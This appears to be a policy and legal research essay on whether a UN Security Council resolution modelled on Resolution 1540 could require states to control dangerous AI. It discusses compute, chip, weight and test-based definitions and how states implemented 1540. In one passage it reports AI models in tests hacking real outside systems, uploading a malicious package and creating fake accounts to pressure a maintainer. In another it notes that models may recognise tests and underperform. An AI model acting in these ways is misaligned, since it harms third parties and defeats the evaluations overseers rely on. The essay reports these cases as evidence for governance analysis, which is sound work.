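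The sponsors first answered that the threat was urgent. Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and Singapore said a treaty would be better in principle but could take years. Resolution 1540 bound every state on the day the Council adopted it, but states were much slower to change what they did. Two years later, about a third of UN members had sent no report, and Ahlström concludes that a Council resolution is not necessarily a prompt answer to an urgent threat. The argument from speed is stronger for AI than it was for Resolution 1540, because the most capable models change within months and a treaty negotiated over five years would describe obsolete systems. But states would also need time to pass national laws, and the Council cannot shorten that step.

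Supporters also argued that existing treaties left a gap. Algeria accepted that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but supported exceptional action because no binding international rules dealt with private actors. Switzerland, South Korea and Jordan took much the same view, preferring treaties but accepting the resolution as an exception.

France responded to the charge that the Council was writing other countries' laws by saying that the Council set the goals and left each state to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. Germany and Spain agreed. This flexibility made the resolution easier to accept but less clear. Switzerland complained that nobody could tell what "appropriate" and "effective" laws were. An AI resolution would face the same trade-off, since precise limits on training or access would be easier to check but harder to defend as mere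 goals.

The sponsors could also point to the unanimous vote, which they won after revising the text three times to meet objections. Spain said openly that the Council was legislating for the whole international community, and thought this made consensus especially important. But the votes of fifteen governments did not amount to consent by the other 176. A government could also vote in favour without accepting the wider power, as Pakistan did when it declared immediately after the vote that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

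States' later conduct is better evidence of acceptance. Some lawyers think that even a resolution beyond the Council's powers can become valid if states act in accordance with it, and Ahlström proposes implementation as a practical test. The result of that test was still doubtful in 2006. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, Indonesia and Cuba repeated their concerns in a Council debate in February 2007. But in November 2022 India and Mexico, two prominent critics in 2004, were both on the Council and voted to renew the 1540 Committee's mandate for ten years. States have largely stopped contesting Resolution 1540, but they have not agreed that the Council may legislate on any subject it chooses. Those that accepted the resolution as an exception could oppose a similar one on AI without contradicting themselves.

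### Whether private AI development threatens the peace

The Council's 2004 finding in Resolution 1540 built on earlier statements. In January 1992, the heads of state and government of its members met and declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace. The Council said so again in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The 2004 finding covers the spread of these weapons to anyone, including governments, although most of the duties in the resolution concern non-state actors. The Council has debated AI since 2023, but it has made no comparable series of findings about it.

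In September 2014, the Security Council determined in Resolution 2177 that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Wang notes that it did so within a month of receiving a joint request for international action. A threat to the peace therefore requires neither a weapon nor hostile intent. This helps the argument for treating AI as a threat, because developers who might cause a disaster would not intend to. But Ebola had already killed more than two thousand people, and the governments of the affected countries wanted the Council's help. The Council also urged states to act without imposing duties under Chapter VII. It was more cautious about other diseases. In 2000 it treated AIDS as a possible risk to stability, and in July 2020 it called COVID-19 "likely to endanger" international peace, which falls short of a finding under Article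 39.

Until recently, the evidence about AI's dangers consisted mostly of forecasts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It also quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke in January 2024 of an "existential threat" from AI developed without guardrails. Article 39 sets no standard of proof, so the Council could rely on opinions like these, but other governments might not find them convincing.

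Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, an American frontier developer, disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its review of the cases, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe similar failures at Meta and Google.

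In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

These incidents happened at several organisations, and nobody had told the models to attack real targets, so a company could cause an attack on another country's systems without intending to. They are weak evidence of a threat to the peace, because the known damage was small and the models were taking hacking tests at the time. In 2004 the British delegate could point to deaths from sarin in Tokyo and anthrax in the United States, and to Al Qaeda's training in the use of poisons. A government opposed to an AI resolution could repeat Pakistan's argument from 2004 that the threat may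 be real but is not imminent. Article 39 does not require a threat to be imminent, so this would be an argument about whether the Council should act rather than whether it legally may.

The Council could most easily justify a finding about terrorists or criminals obtaining dangerous models, since it already treats terrorism as a threat to the peace. It met on 11 September 2026 to mark 25 years since the 2001 attacks, and briefers were expected to discuss militants' growing use of AI, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Negotiations over a joint statement were still reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology. A finding that lawful private development is itself a threat would be much more ambitious. The Council could instead copy the structure of Resolution 1540 and find that the uncontrolled spread of dangerous AI, or loss of control over it, threatens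 the peace, whoever is responsible. It could then direct the detailed duties at private developers. This would avoid implying that companies are more dangerous than governments.

### Legislating without a treaty

In 2004 the Security Council extended the weapons treaties' prohibitions to non-state actors. Governments disagreed about the Council's methods, but none argued that private parties had a right to make nerve gas. There is no similar agreement about AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

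Without an AI treaty, the Council could not present a resolution as filling a gap in rules states had already accepted. It would have to write the basic rule itself and decide which models are dangerous without an agreed list or definition. India warned in 2004 that applying the usual arms control categories to new fields, where definitions were not well established, would lead to conflicting interpretations. It also complained that export controls had often denied useful technology to responsible countries, and China insisted on developing countries' right to share in dual-use science. These concerns would be greater for AI than for nerve gas, because most uses of AI are peaceful and almost no uses of nerve gas are.

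On the other hand, the lack of an AI treaty would remove some objections. Mexico was particularly worried about the Council legislating on subjects that already had their own rules, and Indonesia feared that a new committee would undermine the IAEA. There is no established inspection system for AI that a resolution could disrupt.

Making the resolution temporary would be one way to make up for the lack of consent. Switzerland wanted the 2004 duties to be provisional and open to review. Nigeria and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, wanted states to negotiate a treaty that could follow the resolution. States did adopt a treaty against nuclear terrorism in 2005, but no treaty has replaced Resolution 1540 as a whole, and its duties continue indefinitely.

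An AI resolution could set its duties to expire after, say, five years, which would give states a reason to negotiate a treaty. Any permanent member could then end the duties by vetoing a renewal, but without an expiry date, any permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing repeal, even after most states had come to regard them as harmful or out of date. Because AI changes so quickly, an expiry date seems the smaller risk, particularly if the Council set it far enough ahead for parliaments to pass laws and judge how they worked.

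### The danger of abuse

Resolution 1373 obliged every state to punish terrorism but did not define it, so each government could choose its own definition. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws since September 2001 (*In the Name of Security*, 2012). Many of these laws were broad enough to cover peaceful dissent. Ethiopia's 2009 law, for example, made it a crime to publish statements that might encourage terrorism, and in 2012 a court used it to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison. A duty to the UN makes such laws easier to justify and harder for other countries to criticise, although governments that want to jail critics do not need the Council's permission.

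Democracies overreached as well. Britain relied on Resolution 1373 for an order letting its finance ministry freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck the order down in *Ahmed*, partly because the resolution had not required the government to act on suspicion alone. Two years earlier, in *Kadi*, the European Union's highest court had annulled a measure freezing the assets of a Saudi businessman whom the Council had listed as a supporter of Al Qaeda, because he had had no proper chance to see or answer the evidence. Gordon's *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* describes such European rulings as finding some of the Council's enforcement actions inconsistent with international law, but the judges in these two cases annulled British and European measures and left the Council's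 resolutions in place. The rulings therefore did little for people in countries without independent courts.

Resolution 1540 has been less open to this kind of abuse because its subject is narrow, and a government would find it difficult to accuse a newspaper of possessing a chemical weapon. Rules on AI would be easier to abuse because people use AI to write, search, translate and organise. A government with a duty to control "dangerous AI" could refuse a licence to a chatbot that criticised its leaders, or require companies to identify their users and hand over their conversations. It could also ban open-weight models on the ground that nobody can monitor what people do with them. Such a ban would sometimes be a legitimate safety measure, and outsiders would often find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or political control.

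As a partial remedy, Sweden proposed in 2004 that the resolution guarantee access to national courts for anyone whose rights were violated in carrying it out. The Council left this out. An AI resolution could include it, along with a statement that the resolution does not authorise controls on opinions or lawful speech. Such wording has had limited effect. Resolution 2178 required states to respect human rights when acting against foreign fighters, yet Letta Tayler's 2016 article on the resulting laws has the phrase "human rights rollbacks" in its title. A narrow definition of the models that states must control would probably do more, because a government could not claim that the Council required it to regulate ordinary chatbots.

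### A duty that may already exist

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues, without relying on the Council's powers, that states must already take precautions against AI. Its argument rests on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before they act against serious and irreversible harm. The article treats this as a general principle of international law, which would bind all states without a treaty. Combined with the right to life, the principle would require governments to regulate against the risk of extinction from AI, even though experts agree only that the risk is above zero.

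If this is correct, the objection about consent is much weaker, because the Council would be adding detail to a duty that states already have. The permanent members would have the same duty as other states, including for their own AI projects. Because the duty would come from human rights law, a government that relied on it to control AI could hardly claim to be exempt from the rest of that law, including freedom of expression.

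The argument has a weak foundation, however. The article acknowledges that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the United States has long treated precaution as a policy approach, not a binding rule. The duty is also vague, so the Council would still have to settle the practical details in an AI resolution or leave them to each state. Governments that objected to Council legislation in 2004 would therefore have most of the same reasons to object again.

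## Defining the dangerous AI that states would have to control

A Security Council resolution on AI would have to define what states must control. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, could refer to lists that governments had spent decades compiling of the materials and equipment used to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no comparable list exists for AI. The Council could require states to control the computing used in training, the chips that perform it, the model weights, or any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests. Computing and chips are the easiest to measure, but the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so a fixed limit would probably be out of date within a few years.

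### How Resolution 1540 borrows its lists

The lists behind the term "related materials" come mostly from supplier arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 participants at the end of 2022, according to SIPRI. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, had 42. The Australia Group keeps the lists for chemical and biological items. Members negotiate changes to the lists, and each government then writes them into its own law. The European Union does this for all its member states through a common regulation. The process is slow. SIPRI reports that each group adopted only a small number of changes in 2022.

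A good list entry describes something an official can check. If the entry names a chemical, a customs laboratory can test whether a drum contains it. But companies, regulators and other governments interpret the same entries differently, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018), a guide to the system.

The supplier lists barely mention AI. If an AI resolution copied Resolution 1540's definition of related materials, each state would therefore have to control little beyond what was on its own control list, and a state without a list would have to control almost nothing.

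The most detailed definitions the Council could borrow instead are in the draft treaty against superintelligence by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. One version, outlined in MIRI's *Summary*, begins as an agreement between the United States and China. Another, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is open to all states from the start. Both use the same limits:

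- Developers may train models freely with less than 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros).
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need approval, and their government must report the training to an international body before it begins.
- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is banned, and so is further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by the American company NVIDIA.

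The annotated draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An AI resolution could use a similar rule for a wider range of dangers. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that a developer had passed a limit without a licence, not that the model was dangerous.

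MIRI's thresholds are meant to stop frontier development altogether, so they would need to change to suit a licensing system. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

### Training compute

A government could calculate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of that speed they reach in practice. For example, 25,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so compute is more useful than any of the other three objects for a government that wants to step in before the model exists.

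The developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, and a cloud company that rents out the chips knows some of this. Outsiders mostly have to guess. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that the leading models had taken roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶, some much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. A state would therefore need a legal power to demand them.

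A developer could evade a compute limit by dividing training into stages and counting each separately. To prevent this, the annotated draft treats any process that adjusts a model's weights as training, and applies the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP to all further work on models that existed before the treaty. A developer could also try to evade the limit by changing the precision of its calculations, since chips can perform more operations per second when each is less precise. The draft therefore counts the raw operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

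A company could also disguise training as something else, such as answering customers' questions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its purpose and the chip-hours it used. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive auditors. That may be accurate enough for their aim, which is to check how a company divides its computing between research and customers, but it would not be for a limit as low as MIRI's. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 per cent would be 60,000 chips, which at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in under five hours.

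Distillation makes it harder to define dangerous AI by training compute. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for far less compute. A government that counted only the small model's own training would miss most of the compute behind that ability.

### How a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding better training methods, so the same ability takes less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the reduction a compute efficiency gain. To estimate it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then assumed that

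C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. The constant k shows how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which came in several sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six.

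Suppose that a dangerous capability, such as expert help with making a pathogen, takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that the Council sets its limit there. At a sixfold yearly gain, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It would take 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, after about 2.6 years. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain, for which Ho and colleagues give several estimates:

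| Yearly gain | Basis for the estimate | FLOP needed after one year | Years until 10²⁵ is enough | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | LLaMA 2 models | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 6-fold | average of the three generations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | models with the most efficient methods | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 20-fold | LLaMA 3.1 models | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 | 1.5 |

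The full range is even wider, from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they lack the data to check. This may exaggerate the danger from small developers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, which began replacing an older language model design in 2017. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. If much of the measured progress works only at large scale, developers with few chips will benefit less from it than the table suggests. Distillation has the opposite effect, making small developers more capable than estimated, and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

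Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this threshold to define a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote about frontier progress in a post of 4 December 2026. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he confirmed that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single training run. McCandlish said the threshold had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules.

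In *backslashN's Shortform* on the internet forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, which may have used several times as much compute. That is a fair reading, and it would mean that a limit of 10²⁶ still covers the newest models but not those slightly behind them, which may also be dangerous.

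Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Sacks objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and help richer ones. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would also offset only about fifteen months of progress, assuming a sixfold gain each year.

### AI chips

A government that controlled AI chips would keep a register of their number, type and location, and of how they were connected. It could start registering chips at the factory, because a few companies dominate production. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. States without chip factories would register imports instead, which would resemble the border controls that Resolution 1540 already requires.

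Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s and that frontier developers do not use most of it. Cloud companies, universities, other businesses and governments would therefore have to register too. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A limit at that level would exempt home computers but cover many ordinary research groups.

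The chip limit is set so low to support the limit on training. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so nobody with an undeclared cluster can easily carry out a banned training run. But the two limits protect against a given capability only while that capability needs a lot of compute. After five years of sixfold annual gains, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²². The same 16 chips could perform that in nine days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. If the Council set an AI resolution to expire after five years, its original chip limit might be of little use by the end.

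Owners could evade the register by smuggling chips or by spreading them over several sites and linking them for training. The annotated draft counts chips as one cluster if a fast enough network links them or if they work on the same task, wherever they are. It also restricts research into methods that would make it easier to train on scattered or consumer hardware. This restriction would be much more intrusive than anything in Resolution 1540, because governments would have to stop people from publishing ideas.

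### Model weights and open-weight models

Anyone who obtains a dangerous model's weights can skip the training, so a limit on compute does not stop them. A government that controlled weights would have to establish which files were dangerous, who had copies and how well they guarded them. At first only the developer and the cloud companies that run its model hold the weights, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

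Weights are also hard to describe in a control list. Software can recognise an exact copy of a file, but a little further training changes the file while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. A list would therefore have to identify weights by how the developer trained the model or by what the model can do. The US Commerce Department used the first method in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which in January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted open-weight models. The department withdrew the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied.

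China has taken a similar approach to published technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but not giving foreigners access to one through a website or app. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

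Exempting what is already public makes sense because no government can recall it. But under an AI resolution with the same exemption, a developer could escape the controls by publishing its model. The Council could prevent this by requiring a licence to publish a model for the first time. China's simplified licensing might become such a check if it applied to new releases and officials tested the models before approving them.

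The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the strongest closed ones. American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The chairs see a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. An AI resolution therefore could not treat possessing a capable open model the way Resolution 1540 treats possessing sarin, because that would make ordinary businesses criminals.

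If the Council required companies to guard their model weights, the rule would mostly delay the spread of dangerous abilities, perhaps only for the months before an open model caught up. Once a dangerous ability was public, governments would have to rely on guarding pathogens and nuclear material, which Resolution 1540 already requires.

### Tested capabilities

Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. In one kind of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers decide in advance which results would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as a finding that a model can help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A regulator could adopt the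 same test and set the threshold itself.

The developer holds the model, so a government would need a right of access and people able to test it. Few states have such people. The full test is also possible only after the developer has trained the model, and by then a thief could already steal the weights.

A score that is easy to calculate would make testing simpler. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In the figures 机器之心 reproduces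 from his post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of many benchmarks (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer can make it look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers do not pay for low loss. To look weak on a test of useful abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

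The indexes have a different weakness. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has points that always represent the same increase in capability. A rule forbidding models more than ten points above today's best would therefore have no fixed meaning. This problem is much less serious for a test of something specific, such as whether a model helps novices complete a dangerous procedure.

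A developer could still evade such a test by running it without the tools or extra training that would bring out the model's full ability. The model might also recognise the test and hold back. 机器之心 notes that Claude Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested among four models in one of Anthropic's audits. That audit tested for misbehaviour, but the same awareness could distort a test of dangerous skills.

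An AI resolution would also need to require developers to test a model before they use it internally. In November 2026 Anthropic was using an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A law that required tests only before release would have let Anthropic use its most capable model internally without testing it.

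### The objection to nuclear analogies

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the American defence policy specialists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear controls are a poor model for AI. They point out that a nuclear chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce enough that exporting countries can decide who gets them. AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but advanced NVIDIA chips have reportedly been smuggled to China on a large scale, other countries may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

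Horowitz and Kahn also stress that AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, and that its military value increases gradually. Having even one old nuclear bomb completely changes a country's position, whereas having a slightly better model brings a slight advantage. They would rather build on bodies that set common standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

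Supporters of hardware controls reply that governments can find and count chips and large data centres because they are physical objects. MIRI's draft concentrates on hardware for this reason, since software is much harder to monitor. Even if chips are smuggled, the buyers still have to gather enough of them, power them and run them for months, and bigger projects are harder to hide. But the project size needed for a given capability shrinks every year, so chip controls can hold back the newest capabilities for a while but cannot keep any particular capability out of reach permanently. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls cause some delay, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long it would last and whether it would justify the drawbacks.

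Their objection also applies less to Resolution 1540 than to the NPT, because the Council included biological weapons in the resolution and so has already told states to control a field that has no scarce ingredient. Such controls are bound to let more through than controls on uranium.

The argument about degrees is a bigger problem, because a law has to draw a line. Laws often do this for things that vary by degree. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires factories to declare certain chemicals only above set quantities. But those quantities can stay the same for decades, because the amount of a chemical needed to make a weapon hardly changes.

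### Keeping the definition up to date

An AI resolution would probably work best if states used a compute threshold to identify which developers had to come forward, then set their duties according to how their models performed on tests. This way, a low threshold would do less harm, since a small developer whose model passed would have few further duties. That would answer part of Sacks's complaint, though the developer would still have to pay for the tests.

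The Council would also have to decide who could change the numbers. If they were in the resolution itself, any permanent member could veto a change. The annotated draft gives the job to a technical body. Its head can change the training limits or the size that defines a declared cluster immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a fifteen-member council approves it by majority. In the version between the United States and China, either country can refuse the change. The technical body also tests new models to check whether the limits are still low enough.

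In Resolution 1718 (2006), the Council banned supplying North Korea with items on lists derived from the supplier arrangements, and let a committee add others. An AI committee could have a similar power over compute limits and required tests. National laws would then need to refer to the committee's current list, because parliaments could not pass a new act every year.

Such references would revive Pakistan's 2004 objection to lists written by closed groups of exporters. A committee with members from every region might be more acceptable, but it would be larger and would probably take longer to agree. If lowering a limit took two years, the compute needed for a given capability could fall to about a thirty-sixth of its earlier level.

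## How states have turned Resolution 1540 into national law

By 2016, twelve years after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, UN members had taken just under half of the legal and practical steps that the 1540 Committee looks for. Most had banned private actors from making or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Far fewer had rules for guarding related materials or controlling their export, and those rules were weakest in Africa and for biological materials. This gap matters because an AI resolution would depend more on licensing and security rules than on bans.

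### From a Council decision to a statute

Resolution 1540 binds governments, but a court cannot normally jail a smuggler for breaching it, so each state has to create the offence in its own law. The Council left the method to "national procedures" and asked only that the laws be "appropriate" and "effective". The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), its second comprehensive review, describes several methods. Some states rely on constitutions that give treaties direct effect in domestic law. Others have amended their penal codes, passed acts to implement the weapons treaties, or counted their existing anti-terrorism laws towards compliance.

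These borrowed laws often leave gaps. The Committee found that even states with legislation for all the relevant treaties often failed to cover everything in paragraph 2. Anti-terrorism laws generally require a terrorist purpose, which Resolution 1540 does not. Most of A. Q. Khan's suppliers wanted money, so such a law would not have applied to them.

Malaysia had no suitable law when a local factory made centrifuge parts for Khan's network. In 2004 the police arrested B. S. A. Tahir, the Sri Lankan businessman who arranged the work, under a security law that allowed detention without trial. The government released him in 2008 without charge. In *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, gives Resolution 1540 as the reason the country had to set up export controls. American pressure also mattered. NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, describes Malaysia's lax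 controls as a serious obstacle to better relations with the United States. American experts and officials helped draft the Strategic Trade Act, and Malaysia offered it as one of the "house gifts" that governments brought to a summit in Washington in 2010.

The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) regulates export, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, along with other activities that could help someone design or produce weapons of mass destruction. The act came into force on 1 January 2011. Slides from MITI, the trade ministry, show that a Strategic Trade Secretariat inside the ministry administers the act, while other agencies issue licences and enforce the rules. Penalties range from large fines to long prison terms, and the act allows a death sentence when certain offences cause a death.

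A company checks whether its product is on the Strategic Items List, registers it and applies for a permit. When MITI (2025) revised the list, it gave companies one month to recheck their products and promised to process applications within five working days.

On 14 July 2025 the ministry applied the act to AI hardware. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that, effective immediately, anyone needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The ministry relied on section 12, a catch-all clause for unlisted goods. *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the clause applies when someone knows or reasonably believes that goods may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The ministry's actual concern was that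 traders were using Malaysia to get round American export controls.

This stretches the clause, since few buyers of AI chips are making such weapons. As Kim feared, controls meant for non-state actors have also come to serve rivalry between states. But it shows how quickly a government can act once it has a statute and an office to run it. Malaysia took six years to pass the act but extended it to AI chips with a single directive. If training became six times more efficient each year, a fixed compute limit would be about 47,000 times too high by the time a state as slow as Malaysia had passed its law.

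Pakistan moved much faster, adopting an export control act in September 2004 even though it had argued against Council legislation that April. The act covers goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and sets a maximum prison sentence of fourteen years. In 2007 the government set up a Strategic Export Control Division in the foreign ministry to run the licensing. Khan had confessed only seven months before the act, so Pakistan was under heavy pressure to pass one regardless of what the Council did.

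### How the 1540 Committee counts national measures

The 1540 Committee keeps a matrix for every UN member. According to its *1540 Matrices*, the Group of Experts prepares each one, mainly from the state's own reports, and adds official information from other sources. The state can then comment, and the Committee approves the result. By 2016 the experts increasingly had to rely on laws and documents they found themselves.

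In that year each matrix had 332 boxes for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3: 78 for bans on weapons activities, 98 for accounting and security, and 156 for border and export controls. An X means the experts found evidence of a relevant step, not that the state has fully met the duty, and the Committee says the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means there is too little information.

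A state can therefore receive an X for a treaty, or for a law that no official has ever applied. In 2016 the Committee credited 179 states with legal measures to account for nuclear material in production, mostly because they had safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Only 108 had enforcement measures.

The totals can also change without any change in the law. Some of the marks the experts added for 2016 were for pre-2010 laws they had not previously recorded. The number of states with rules on accounting for biological materials in production fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016, and the Committee attributes the drop in this area to a stricter reading of the laws. Over the same five years, the number with controls on the financing of illicit trade rose from about 35 to about 110. These controls were mainly laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which many governments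 had other reasons to pass.

### The measured record

The number of states with laws implementing the resolution grew quickly at first. The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) found that at least 140 states had legislated against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, compared with 65 in 2006. The number with legal frameworks on making nuclear materials rose from 32 in 2006 to 71 in 2009 and more than 120 in 2011. The first comprehensive review, in 2009, mostly produced recommendations, including better information-gathering and more help for states that had never reported.

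By the Committee's later count, the average state had 93 measures in place in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. The last figure is 48 per cent of the maximum. The 1540 Committee also broke the 2016 total down by duty and weapon:

| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All three | Change since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on weapons activities (paragraph 2) | 61% | 74% | 62% | 66% | +15 points |
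| Accounting, security and physical protection (paragraph 3a and b) | 53% | 40% | 27% | 42% | +5 points |
| Border and export controls (paragraph 3c and d) | 44% | 44% | 40% | 43% | +5 points |
| All measures | 51% | 50% | 42% | 48% | +7 points |

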